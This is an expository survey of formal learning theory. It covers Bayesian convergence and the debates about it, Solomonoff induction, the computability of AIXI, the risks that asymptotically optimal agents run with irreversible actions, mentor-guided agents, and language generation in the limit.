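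The theorem also applies to data streams. For any prior over streams and any Borel hypothesis H, the learner's confidence in H tends to 1 if H is true and to 0 if it is false as the data come in, on a set of streams to which her prior gives probability one. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a version for hypotheses with any number of quantifiers, expressed in a formal language that includes arithmetic.

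We can see from betting why her confidence in H should settle. If it kept moving between 0.1 and 0.9, someone could repeatedly buy bets on H from her at the low price and sell them back at the high one, for an unlimited profit. But she considers each price fair, so she must give zero probability to such an endless run of profits.

This guarantee removes the distinctions between the upper levels of the hierarchy. By rounding her confidence to "yes" or "no", the learner can decide any Borel hypothesis in the limit, outside a set of probability zero. Ignoring that set is in effect a background assumption that brings every Borel hypothesis down to Delta-2.

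### What the null sets hide

Kelly argues in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* that a learner's assigning failure a low prior probability is no substitute for avoiding it. Take the hypothesis "only finitely many 1s appear", and suppose a Bayesian thinks that, with probability ½, the digits come from endless tosses of a fair coin. With probability ½, the Bayesian thinks, they instead come from such tosses up to some stopping place and are all 0 afterwards. In that case, the stopping place is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, and so on.

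If the 1s appear at places 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever, then by place 999 she is almost certain that they have stopped. The 1 at place 1,000 reduces her confidence almost to zero, but by place 9,999 she is almost certain again. Her confidence never converges, although a very short program generates the stream. She could avoid this failure by giving the stream positive probability in advance, but a demon could then produce another stream on which she fails, since no method can decide this hypothesis in the limit.

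If the 1s stop, her confidence in the hypothesis tends to 1, and if they don't, it falls close to zero infinitely often. Rounding her confidence to 0 or 1 therefore verifies the hypothesis in the limit, which is the best the problem allows. A second Bayesian, who is certain that the digits come from endless tosses of a fair coin, gives the hypothesis probability zero forever and is wrong on every stream where the 1s stop. By the convergence theorem, each learner is certain that she will succeed. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either prior, but the first learner does better by the limiting standard.

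Kelly also objects that the guarantee depends on *countable additivity*. Under this axiom, the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose an ornithologist gives probability ½ to "all ravens are black". The probabilities that the first non-black raven is number 1, 2, 3 and so on must then add up to the other ½. Beyond some raven, the remaining probabilities must add up to very little, so a long enough run of black ravens must make her confident that all are black.

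Without the axiom, she could give probability zero to the first non-black raven appearing at each possible position and still give ½ to one appearing somewhere. She would then learn nothing from seeing black ravens. If all ravens were black, an outcome to which she gives probability ½, her confidence in it would stay at ½ forever. A learner's ability to generalize therefore depends partly on the axiom, which prevents her from expecting exceptions without also expecting them to show up by some particular time.

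### Are Bayesians immodest?

In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot uses the convergence theorem to accuse Bayesians of pride ("orgulity" is an old word for it). He considers a learner who is open-minded about H, meaning that whatever data she has seen, some continuation would make her confident that H is true and another would make her confident that it is false. The first Bayesian above is open-minded about whether the 1s stop. A demon who chooses the data can raise and lower such a learner's confidence forever, yet she must be certain in advance that this won't happen.

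Belot adds that her failures are not rare by a standard that ignores her prior. Suppose an opponent and a demon take turns adding finite stretches of data, with the opponent going first. Topologists call a set of streams *meagre* if the demon can always keep the resulting stream out of it. On each of his turns, the demon can push the learner's confidence above 0.9 and then below 0.1, so the streams on which she succeeds are meagre. Cover's procedure likewise succeeds at only a meagre set of irrational chances, although the irrational chances at which it fails have total length zero.

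Jessi Cisewski and colleagues replied in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018) that this topological standard defeats itself. The streams on which the share of 1s tends to a limit are also meagre, because the demon can use his turns to drive the share alternately towards 0 and towards 1. Someone who followed the standard would therefore have to be confident that observed frequencies never converge. This is a convincing objection to treating meagre sets as improbable, but it doesn't explain why a learner should be certain of success in a problem where she can prove that every method fails on some streams.

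Adam Elga gives up countable additivity instead. In *Bayesian Humility* (2016), he points out that Belot's argument doesn't apply to Bayesians who don't regard the axiom as a requirement of rationality. For example, the ornithologist whose confidence stays at ½ gives probability ½ to never finding the truth. This reply permits modesty but loses the general theorem that made Bayesian learning look reliable. Brian Weatherson proposed in 2015 that a modest learner should assign each claim a range of probabilities instead of a precise one.

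### Is probability one good enough?

Suppes (1998), in *Review of The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, thinks that probability one is reliable enough and that worrying about exceptions of probability zero is remote from science. He suspects that physicists would see this worry as a sign of bad methodology or joke about it. He is closer to Kelly on countable additivity, and sympathizes with the common Bayesian view that it is not always desirable.

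More broadly, Suppes complains that Kelly wants computability to replace probability as the central concept in the study of scientific method, but doesn't work through a single scientific case in detail. He calls the gap between the theory and scientific practice enormous, and notes that Kelly openly admits it. He also objects that Kelly adopts the word "reliability" without seriously examining its long history in statistics.

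Part of this dispute comes from confusing two kinds of guarantee. The fairness test succeeds with probability one under every possible chance of heads, so its guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about the coin. Suppes's defence seems right for guarantees of this kind, and Kelly adopted them in his later work with Genin. A Bayesian's guarantee holds with probability one only under her own prior. Kelly's complaint is much stronger against this kind, because the two Bayesians who disagree about whether the 1s stop have the same guarantee.

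The charge that the theory is remote from practice has also weakened since 1998. Schulte's study of conservation laws applied the theory to real data, and Boeken and colleagues apply the topological criterion to *conditional independence*, which researchers use to infer causes from statistics. For instance, researchers may ask whether stained fingers still help predict lung cancer once we know exactly how much smoke a person has inhaled. If the quantity we condition on, here the amount of smoke, varies continuously and our measurements have finite precision, no test converges to the right answer in general.

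The difficulty is that very small differences in the amount of smoke could carry hidden information. If the amount's remote decimal places encoded whether a person's fingers were stained, we could work that out from the exact amount, and the two other facts would be conditionally independent given that amount. Changing those decimal places hardly changes the probability of any finite-precision result, so every distribution has others arbitrarily close to it for which the opposite answer is correct.

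Boeken and colleagues make the question solvable by assuming a limit on how fast the probabilities for one of the other variables can change as the amount of smoke changes. This assumption is refutable, unlike the ornithologist's assumption that one colour of swan eventually prevails, so a statistician can test it along with the original hypothesis. Here the complexity of a hypothesis, in Kelly's sense, determines what a statistician has to assume.

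### Can Bayesian updating solve every solvable problem?

A Bayesian can also try to meet Kelly's standard of success on every possible stream. The philosopher John Earman conjectured in 1992 that if any method reliably solves a problem, some method that uses Bayesian updating does too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cory Juhl proved this in 1997 for problems in which each observation has only two possible outcomes, such as a green or a blue emerald. The general case is still open.

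The conjecture is easy to prove when only countably many streams are possible, as in the emerald and swan problems. The learner gives every possible stream positive probability. By the convergence theorem, she can fail only on a set of streams with probability zero. Such a set contains no possible stream, so she never fails.

This reasoning fails with uncountably many streams, because every prior must give most individual streams probability zero. The learner then needs a prior that also works on those streams. For ravens, she can give probability ½ to "all ravens are black" and ½ to the hypothesis that a fair coin toss decides whether each raven is black or some other colour. After *n* black ravens, the odds in favour of the generalization are 2^*n* to 1, and the first raven of another colour reduces its probability to zero. She therefore converges to the truth on every stream, including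 those to which she gave probability zero.

Earman's conjecture concerns ideal learners. It fails for programs, because a program can test some theories only if it can delay rejecting them after the data contradict them, and a Bayesian must reject them immediately. For ideal learners, Baltag and colleagues have already proved a similar result about belief revision, with a plausibility ranking in place of a prior. The conjecture, like their result, is only that a suitable starting point exists for each solvable problem. It leaves open how a learner who doesn't yet have a solution could find that starting point.

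## Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI: the hierarchy applied to agents

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using a single prior for every prediction problem. It gives some probability to every pattern a program could generate. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action with AIXI, a hypothetical agent that uses such a prior to decide what to do. No computer can run either, and since 2015 researchers have used the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how far from computable they are.

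### A mixture of all computable predictors

A *probability measure* μ assigns each finite sequence *x* the probability μ(*x*) that the stream begins with *x*. For example, tosses of a fair coin give every sequence of *n* digits the probability 2^−*n*. Under μ, the probability that the next digit after *x* is 1 is μ(*x*1)/μ(*x*). The measure is computable if a program can calculate μ(*x*) for every *x* to any desired precision.

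There are only countably many programs, so we can number the computable measures μ1, μ2 and so on, give each a positive weight, make the weights add up to 1, and define

ξ(*x*) = *w*1μ1(*x*) + *w*2μ2(*x*) + …

This sum is a *universal mixture*. Each time a digit appears, the mixture in effect multiplies every measure's weight by the probability that measure gave to the digit, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, so measures that predict well gain weight.

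To compare predictors, charge each one −log₂ *p* bits per digit, where *p* is the probability it gave to the digit that appeared. A correct prediction made with certainty costs nothing, and a probability of ½ costs one bit. The total cost on *x* is −log₂ μ(*x*), because the successive probabilities multiply to μ(*x*). Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, then needs only one line to bound the mixture's *regret*, the amount by which its cost exceeds another predictor's. The sum ξ(*x*) is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for a measure μ with weight *w* we have ξ(*x*) ≥ *w*μ(*x*), and therefore

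−log₂ ξ(*x*) ≤ −log₂ μ(*x*) + log₂(1/*w*).

If μ has weight 1/1,024, the mixture never pays more than 10 bits above what μ pays, however long the stream runs.

If the stream is computable, some measure on the list gives it probability 1. If that measure has weight 1/1,024, the mixture's total log loss is at most 10 bits, so it gives the correct digit a probability of ½ or less at most ten times. The probability it gives the correct next digit tends to 1. If a computable measure generates the digits at random, the mixture's predictions converge to that measure's predictions with probability 1.

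The regret bound holds on every stream, including uncomputable ones. Sterkenburg compares it to Reichenbach's defence of induction. The mixture may fail, but it does well whenever some computable predictor does. "Does well" here means having a low total log loss, which is not quite the same as converging. Suppose a computable predictor gives the correct *t*th digit the probability 1 − 1/*t*, from the second digit onward. Its predictions converge to the truth, but its total loss after *T* digits is log₂ *T* bits. The bound allows the mixture to lose that much too, so the mixture could make a bad mistake every time the amount of data doubled without violating the bound.

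### Putnam's diagonal argument

In his 1963 criticism of Carnap, Putnam set two conditions for a universal method of prediction. It should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should be computable itself. He proved that no method meets both.

Given any computable predictor, a demon always shows a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most ½. Since the predictor is a program, another program can run it and produce the demon's whole stream. So the stream is computable, yet the predictor never gives more than ½ to the digit that comes next. It pays at least one bit per digit, while a program that generates the stream would pay nothing. (If the demon can only approximate the probabilities, he may not recognize an exact tie, but he can always find a digit with a probability below 0.6, which is good enough.)

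The universal mixture meets the first condition, so it must violate the second. It does so because no program can list all the computable measures, just as none can list all the programs that always stop. A program can list a smaller class, such as the primitive recursive measures, and compute a mixture over it. The regret bound still holds for every measure in that class, but the demon can construct a computable stream on which this mixture fails.

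### Programs that may stop printing

No program can list exactly those programs that print digits forever. The standard version of Solomonoff's theory, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, avoids this problem by admitting all programs as candidates, since these are easy to list.

M(*x*) is the probability that a universal computer's output begins with *x* when its program is an endless series of fair coin tosses. A program of *n* bits contributes 2^−*n*, so short programs count most. Some programs print a few digits and then stop printing. M(*x*0) and M(*x*1) can therefore add up to less than M(*x*), and the difference is the probability that the output stops after *x*. A function that can lose probability in this way is a *semimeasure*. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the example of halving all the fair coin's probabilities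 except that of the empty sequence, which stays at 1. This describes a source that never prints anything with probability ½, and otherwise prints fair coin tosses.

A program can approximate M(*x*) by running all programs side by side and adding each one's contribution once it has printed *x*. The total rises towards M(*x*) without exceeding it. Functions that a program can approximate from below are called *lower semicomputable*. M is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and it is equivalent to a mixture of all such semimeasures. This class therefore contains its own universal mixture, unlike the class of computable measures.

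Sterkenburg, who first developed this criticism at length in a 2018 dissertation, argues that M only appears to meet both of Putnam's conditions when we weaken the second from "computable" to "lower semicomputable". To predict, we need the ratio M(*x*1)/M(*x*). Our estimate of this ratio rises with each new contribution we find to the numerator and falls with each one we find to the denominator, so we can't tell whether the current estimate is too high or too low.

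A modified version of the demon argument proves that the predictions are not lower semicomputable. Suppose that a program could approximate from below the probability that the next digit is 1. The demon searches for a number of further 1s after which this probability exceeds ½. He must find one, because the stream that continues with 1s forever is computable, and the predictor converges on every computable stream. He shows that many 1s and then a 0. He repeats this forever, so each 0 arrives when the predictor gives 1 a probability above ½. A program could carry out this procedure, so the resulting stream is computable, but the predictor doesn't converge on it.

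Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable. Putnam's original argument rules out a universal method among the limit-computable predictors. With an oracle for the halting problem, we can run any such predictor and construct a limit-computable stream on which it fails. The same argument applies at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

### Is Solomonoff's predictor a useful ideal?

Hutter and his colleagues reply that the theory describes an ideal that a program can approach. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, say that it arguably solves the problem of induction. They stress that it learns quickly. If someone who knew the true probabilities would make *E* errors, Solomonoff's predictor makes *E* plus a number of order √*E* on average. They consider an ideal useless unless it is at least limit computable. A limit-computable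 function has an *anytime algorithm*, which we can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer that is nearly correct if the algorithm has run long enough. Wyeth and Hutter add that one can treat the mixture as an effective way to combine many predictions without believing that any of the candidates is true.

Sterkenburg answers that a person making predictions has to decide when to stop the algorithm. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's demon defeats it. If no program could make that decision, the ideal is unattainable. He also points out that every computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, since we can choose a universal computer that runs only that predictor within the time allowed. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable predictor.

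He is equally sceptical of the claim that the theory justifies Ockham's razor. Switching to another universal computer changes the length of the shortest program for a sequence by at most a constant, but a bad choice of computers can make that constant as large as we like. We also get the same class of priors if we feed the computer suitably biased coin tosses, and then a program's length no longer determines its probability. The proof of the regret bound requires only that each candidate have positive weight and does not use simplicity.

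Sterkenburg seems right that there is no universal method in Putnam's sense, so the theory solves the problem of induction only for a reasoner who can do more than any program. Part of the theory is still useful for programs. Someone who lists a million plausible predictors and weights them equally can combine them into one whose total log loss on any stream is at most 20 bits more than that of the best predictor on the list. But they have to decide which predictors to list, and a universal prior was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

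### AIXI

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A *policy* chooses an action for every possible history. An *environment* specifies the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. AIXI's prior is a universal mixture of all lower semicomputable environments, usually with weight 2^−*K* for an environment whose shortest program has *K* bits. AIXI follows a policy that maximizes expected total reward under this mixture, with later rewards discounted to keep the total finite.

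In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter used the same mixture to define intelligence as a policy's expected reward, averaged over all these environments. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound of this measure and says the "big crux" is that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use an adversarial environment to prove that AIXI is not computable. If AIXI's policy were computable, some computable environment could run a copy of it, give no reward while the agent followed it, and give a reward of 1 at every step after the agent's first departure. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, so it would come to expect almost no reward from following the policy. The environment would be consistent with everything AIXI had observed, so its weight in AIXI's mixture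 would not have fallen below its initial value *w*. The expected value of departing would therefore be at least *w*. Once the expected value of following the policy fell below *w*, AIXI would depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

The two 2015 papers place the versions of Solomonoff's prior and of AIXI in the hierarchy. "Within ε" means the agent's expected reward is always less than ε below the maximum.

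| Version | Level | Limit computable? |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior M | Sigma-1 | Yes |
| Predictions from M | Delta-2 | Yes |
| Predictions from M, rescaled to add up to 1 | Delta-2 | Yes |
| Predictions using only programs that print forever | Delta-3 | No, for some universal computers |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime, exact | Delta-3 | Not settled |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime, within ε | Delta-2 | Yes |
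| AIXI with an infinite future, original definition, exact | Delta-4 | No, for some universal computers |
| The same, within ε | Delta-3 | No, for some universal computers |
| AIXI with an infinite future, revised definition, exact | Delta-3 | Not settled |
| The same, within ε | Delta-2 | Yes |

Leike and Hutter's abstract states without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the claim. The theorems establish this only for the original definition with an infinite future, and only for some choices of universal computer. The positive results hold for all universal computers.

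### Where the quantifiers come from

The claim "M(*x*) is greater than *q*" is Sigma-1 because it is true exactly when our rising estimate of M(*x*) exceeds *q* at some stage. Conditioning on the data adds a quantifier. The ratio M(*x*1)/M(*x*) is greater than *q* if there is a stage *k* such that for every stage *m*, the estimate of M(*x*1) at stage *k* is more than *q* times the estimate of M(*x*) at stage *m*. "The ratio is less than *q*" has the same form with the two estimates exchanged. A program can therefore determine in the limit whether the ratio is above or below *q*, unless it equals *q*. AIXI conditions on its history in the same way, so if its lifetime is fixed, the expected value of each action is limit computable.

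Comparing actions exactly adds the next quantifier. If one action is better than another, good enough estimates eventually show which. If the two are equally good, their estimates may overtake each other forever, and then an agent that always picks the action with the higher estimate never settles on one. An exactly optimal agent has to break such ties, so it must know when there is one. This difficulty arises even when the agent knows its environment. If that environment is computable and never ends, a program can find a policy within ε of the best, but for exact optimality Leike and Hutter can guarantee only a limit-computable policy.

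An agent that tolerates a small loss doesn't have to determine whether two actions are exactly tied. It can keep its current choice until another action looks better by a fixed margin. Once the estimates have nearly stopped moving, each switch brings a real gain, so the agent can switch only finitely often. If it uses smaller and smaller margins for later steps, the losses add up to less than ε. The ε-optimal versions are therefore one level below the exact ones.

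The infinite future adds a quantifier only under Hutter's original definition. That definition takes the expected reward over the first *m* steps, counting only histories that last at least *m* steps, and then lets *m* grow. Computing this value therefore requires determining which environments go on forever. This is a Pi-2 question, because for every *m* there must be a stage by which the program has produced *m* steps. The definition also leads to odd choices. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives 0.01, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. AIXI chooses the 0.01, because the definition stops counting the other history once *m* exceeds its length. Leike and Hutter's revision counts every reward that arrives, whether or not the environment continues. The expected total can then only rise as *m* grows,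 so a program can approximate it from below and the extra quantifier disappears.

Versions of Solomonoff's predictor differ in whether they include programs that stop printing. Leaving out every such program requires knowing which ones print forever, and this raises the complexity of the predictions to Delta-3. Semimeasures, which Sterkenburg regards as mainly a formal device, have the advantage of keeping the predictions at a level that a program can approximate.

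Wyeth and Hutter extend the analysis from rewards to any continuous utility function. They suggest reading the lost probability as complete ignorance about what happens next, whereas most authors read it as the chance that the agent dies. If the agent assumes the worst wherever it is ignorant, and utilities are never negative, a program can approximate the value of the best policy from below. Wyeth and Hutter note that this doesn't directly improve the known results for agents, because Leike and Hutter's construction needs only limit-computable values.

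### Agents that predict each other

AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so its prior generally leaves out environments that contain another AIXI. Game theorists call this the *grain of truth* problem. A player who learns about her opponents by Bayesian updating must assign positive probability to their actual strategies, but those strategies depend on what they believe about her strategy.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve the problem with a *reflective oracle*. The oracle answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than ½?", even when the program consults the same oracle. It answers at random when the probability equals the threshold in the question, which avoids the contradiction that a diagonal argument would otherwise produce. For example, a program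 could query the oracle about itself and do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers that query by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and both answers are acceptable.

The class of strategies that a program can carry out with such an oracle includes every computable strategy and a mixture over the whole class. So the class, unlike the levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, contains a universal member that gives ordinary probabilities. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, and Wyeth and colleagues use one to construct limit-computable strategies. In every computable game, even if the players don't know which game they are playing, the probability that each strategy is within ε of the best response to the others tends to 1. Sterkenburg's practical objection still applies, because anyone who carried out such a strategy would have to decide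 when to stop computing each move.

### Grading questions and grading agents

Learning theorists fix a question and a set of background assumptions and ask whether any method succeeds, while researchers on universal agents fix one method and ask what it would take to compute it. In learning theory, the hypothesis "only finitely many 1s appear" is Sigma-2, and that level determines what any method can achieve. Leike and Hutter's levels measure how hard an agent is to compute, not what it can learn. For example, a predictor that ignores the data and always expects the next digit of the halting stream learns nothing, but it is also limit computable.

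"In the limit" also means different things in the two literatures. When a program decides a hypothesis in the limit, it produces every conjecture in finite time and settles on the truth as data come in. Solomonoff's predictor needs an endless computation for each prediction, and only then starts to learn from the data. That endless computation gives it powers that no program has. For example, no program can verify in the limit that the data stream is computable. A learner given the answers to the halting problem can, because it can go down a list of all programs and check whether each one prints the right digits so far. In learning theory's terms, Solomonoff's predictor is more powerful than a program and less powerful than an ideal learner.

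Learning theorists allow any set of streams as background assumptions and work out what follows, whereas Hutter's convergence theorems assume that the true source of the data is in the mixture. Leike and Hutter call this assumption rather weak because the class is so large. For a stream without randomness, however, it is strong by the standards of learning theory. There are only countably many computable streams, and an ideal learner who knows that the stream is one of them can solve every question about it in the limit.

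Like any Bayesian prior that gives each possible stream positive probability, the mixture ξ leads a learner to the truth about every Borel hypothesis on every computable stream. A demon can still mislead the learner about whether the 1s stop, but only with an uncomputable stream.

Solomonoff's and Hutter's assumptions give them a bound on how badly the predictor can do before it has learned the pattern, which the classical standards of learning theory lack. The bound covers predictions of the next digit, but general claims are much harder for a universal prior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a finding by Michael Cohen and Hutter about the claim that all future rewards will be non-negative, which has the same form as "all ravens are black". Even if the claim is true, a learner with Solomonoff's prior can become confident of it more slowly than any computable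 function would describe, because a short program can run for an extraordinarily long time before it produces its first exception. At any time, some fairly short program has yet to produce its first exception, and the data haven't yet reduced its share of the probability. The bold ornithologist avoids this delay by conjecturing the generalization from the start.

### Actions that cannot be undone

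In the problems that learning theorists grade, the data arrive whatever the learner conjectures, so a wrong conjecture only causes delay, whereas an agent's mistakes can be permanent. For example, suppose there are two doors that lock behind whoever enters, and every later reward is 1 behind one door and 0 behind the other. For a learner who watches someone else go through, the question of which door is good is as easy as possible, since the first reward settles it. But an agent that has to choose a door without any clue can't be sure of a good result, however much computing power it has. The grade of a question therefore doesn't determine how well an agent can do when it has to act to get the evidence.

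According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI balances exploration against exploitation automatically, because it explores exactly as much as it expects to be useful. That expectation comes from its prior, and Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much harm a prior can do. For any computable policy, such as always pressing the left of two buttons, there is an environment that behaves just as AIXI's usual mixture predicts while the agent presses left, but gives rewards of 0 forever once it presses right. A new prior can give this environment 100 times the weight of the usual mixture and still be universal, since every environment keeps some weight.

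As long as the agent presses left, the special environment and the usual mixture make the same predictions, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. Pressing right has an expected value of less than 0.01. AIXI therefore keeps pressing left unless the expected value of doing so falls below 0.01, even if the right button would give a reward of 1 forever. Leike and Hutter call a prior with this effect a *dogmatic prior*. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to classes of environments that don't include the mixture itself.

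AIXI correctly predicts the results of pressing left here, which is all the convergence theorems guarantee. In learning theory, "the right button is disastrous" and "the right button is wonderful" are the same hypothesis for an agent that always presses left, because they are true on the same data streams. No method can tell them apart from the data that agent sees, so the agent's choice between them always depends on its prior.

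For prediction, changing the universal computer adds only a constant to the regret. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no similar guarantee. AIXI built with one universal prior can score almost as low as possible when its intelligence is measured with another, while any computable policy can score almost as high as possible under some universal prior. They also prove that every policy is *Pareto optimal* over all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Pareto optimality therefore can't be used to choose between policies, just as comparing rules stream by stream in the emerald problem gives no reason to prefer green over grue.

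One remedy is to make the agent explore more. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its expected reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, recall a theorem that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is guaranteed even to come within ε of that best value eventually if ε is less than ¼. Their own agent, AIQI, predicts its future rewards directly instead of modeling its environment. It can come within any chosen ε if its prior contains a grain of truth. It also takes random actions at a fixed rate, so if it runs forever it will try every finite sequence of actions, including any that are disastrous.

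Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that agents that are asymptotically optimal in the strict sense can't avoid this danger. They assume that no course of action brings nearly maximal rewards forever. The agent can then never rule out that something it hasn't tried would be better, so it has to keep trying everything. As a result, for any event, such as the agent's own destruction, with probability one either the event happens or the agent loses the ability to bring it about. An agent behind the wrong door still counts as optimal, because the definition compares it only with what is achievable from there, and no other policy could do better.

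Cohen and colleagues therefore let a mentor do the exploring. Ebtekar and Cohen do the same with a simpler agent. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. If its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that it never causes an event with a sufficiently simple description unless a mentor has caused it before.

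Whether this makes the agent safe depends on the mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen say that no agent can guarantee its own safety in a completely general environment, so agents need some outside guidance. In learning theory's terms, "the mentors avoid disasters" is a background assumption. The agent can't test this assumption by trying the actions the mentors avoid, because they may be irreversible.

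## Producing valid sentences without identifying the language

Users want a language model to produce new, correct sentences, not to identify the grammar of English. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, changed Gold's problem accordingly. As before, a demon picks a target language from a known countable collection and presents a text for it, string by string. After each string, the learner outputs a string of its own. It *generates in the limit* if, from some point on, every output belongs to the target and has not yet appeared in the data. The learner gets no feedback on whether its outputs are correct. All the languages must be infinite, because otherwise the learner could run out of new strings.

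By Gold's theorem, no single learner can identify every regular language from such data, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can generate valid sentences from any countable collection of languages.

Their simplest example is the collection of all arithmetic progressions of integers, some endless in both directions and some only upwards. No learner can identify all of these, because a demon can extend the data downwards whenever the learner guesses a starting number. But after seeing 5 and 8, a learner can correctly output 11, 14, 17 and so on without ever finding out where the target starts or what its step is, because every progression in the collection that contains 5 and 8 also contains those numbers.

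Such guaranteed strings don't always exist. For example, each language might be an arithmetic progression plus any finite set of extra numbers. All the data so far might be extras, so no unseen number belongs to every language that fits. The learner can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers it has seen and adding their difference to the larger one. Eventually both numbers come from the progression, and every output from then on is correct, although the learner can't tell from the data when this has happened.

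### The algorithm

The general method uses a list of the languages. A language on the list is *critical* if it contains all the data so far and is a subset of every earlier language that also contains them. At step *t*, the learner takes the last critical language among the first *t* and outputs the first unseen string in that language.

This works because any language listed before the target K that lacks a string of K drops out when that string appears. After that, every earlier language that fits the data contains K, so K is critical and stays critical. Each critical language is a subset of the critical ones before it, so once the learner's search has reached K, the last critical language is K or a subset of K. Any unseen string from that language is then correct.

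For example, let the list be "all numbers", "all except 1", "all except 2" and so on, a collection that no learner can identify. After the data 3, 1 and 5, the learner considers the first three languages. "All except 1" no longer fits, and "all except 2" lies inside "all numbers", so it is the last critical language, and the learner outputs 4. In general, once the learner has looked far enough down the list, it outputs the second-smallest number it hasn't seen. If the target lacks 7, 7 eventually becomes the smallest unseen number and the learner never outputs it again. If the target is the set of all numbers, every unseen number is correct.

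Gold's demon can still keep the critical language changing forever by withholding each number until the learner guesses that it is missing. This prevents identification by making the learner guess languages that are too small, but the learner can still produce valid strings because every string in those languages belongs to the target.

The algorithm requires checking whether one infinite language contains another, which a program may be unable to do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore give a version that only checks whether particular strings belong to particular languages. It compares the languages on the first *m* strings of a fixed ordering, and increases *m* until the last language that seems critical contains an unseen string from among them. Any of those *m* strings that belongs to that language also belongs to K, so the output, which is one of them, does too.

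### Which collections allow generation?

No learner can generate from the collection of all infinite sets of numbers. Whenever the learner outputs a number that the demon has not yet shown, the demon permanently excludes it and shows a different one. The numbers he shows form an infinite set that contains none of these outputs.

Some uncountable collections do allow generation. Take all sets that contain every even number, every odd number, or both. The learner checks how far the even numbers 2, 4, 6, … and the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, … have each appeared without a gap, then outputs an unseen number of whichever kind has the longer run. If the target contains every even number but lacks 7, the run of odd numbers never gets past 5, while the run of even numbers grows without limit.

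*Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (Li, Han and colleagues, September 2026) gives the exact condition under which generation is possible, with a proof checked by computer. A *witness* for a language is a finite subset of its strings. Given one witness for each language, a language is *active* if the data include its whole witness and the language contains all the data. Generation is possible if and only if one can choose a witness for each language so that, whatever the data, the active languages (if there are any) have infinitely many strings in common.

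The condition is sufficient because the learner can output an unseen string that all the active languages share, and these languages include the target from the time its witness has appeared. To prove that the condition is necessary, Li and colleagues convert any successful learner into one that ignores the order of the data. Its output is correct whenever the strings it has seen all belong to the target and include the target's witness. If some active languages had only finitely many strings in common, the converted learner could be shown exactly those strings. Its output would then have to be a new string that belongs to all of these languages, and no such string exists.

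Angluin's tell-tales have to rule out every smaller language in the collection. Witnesses can be much weaker, because a learner that can never tell the active languages apart may still have plenty of strings to output. For a countable collection, one string per language is enough.

Two collections may each allow generation while their union does not. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) show this in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* with the sets that contain every integer from some point on and the sets that contain every negative integer. A learner can succeed on the first collection by outputting larger and larger numbers, and on the second by outputting negative numbers. Against a learner for the union, the demon shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner outputs a number larger than any shown. The learner must eventually do this, because the target might be the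 set of nonnegative integers. The demon never shows that number, but shows a negative integer, then continues upwards and repeats the process. In the end he has shown every negative integer, so the target belongs to the union, but it lacks infinitely many of the learner's outputs.

### Validity and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner may produce only a small part of the target language. Suppose the *n*th language on the list consists of the numbers from 1 to *n* and all multiples of 2^(*n* − 1), so that the first language contains every number. If the first language is the target and the demon shows 1, 2, 3, … in order, the last critical language at step *n* is the *n*th. From step 3 onward the learner outputs 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, which are all correct but make up almost none of the target.

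Engineers call this failure *mode collapse* in a generative model. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a learner could avoid both mode collapse and *hallucination*, which here means producing strings outside the target. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered that it can't for most collections. They replace the demon's text with random samples from an unknown distribution that gives every string of the target positive probability. A learner is *consistent* if the probability that it can output only new, valid strings tends to 1 as the sample grows. It has *breadth* if the probability that it can output every unseen string of the target tends to 1.

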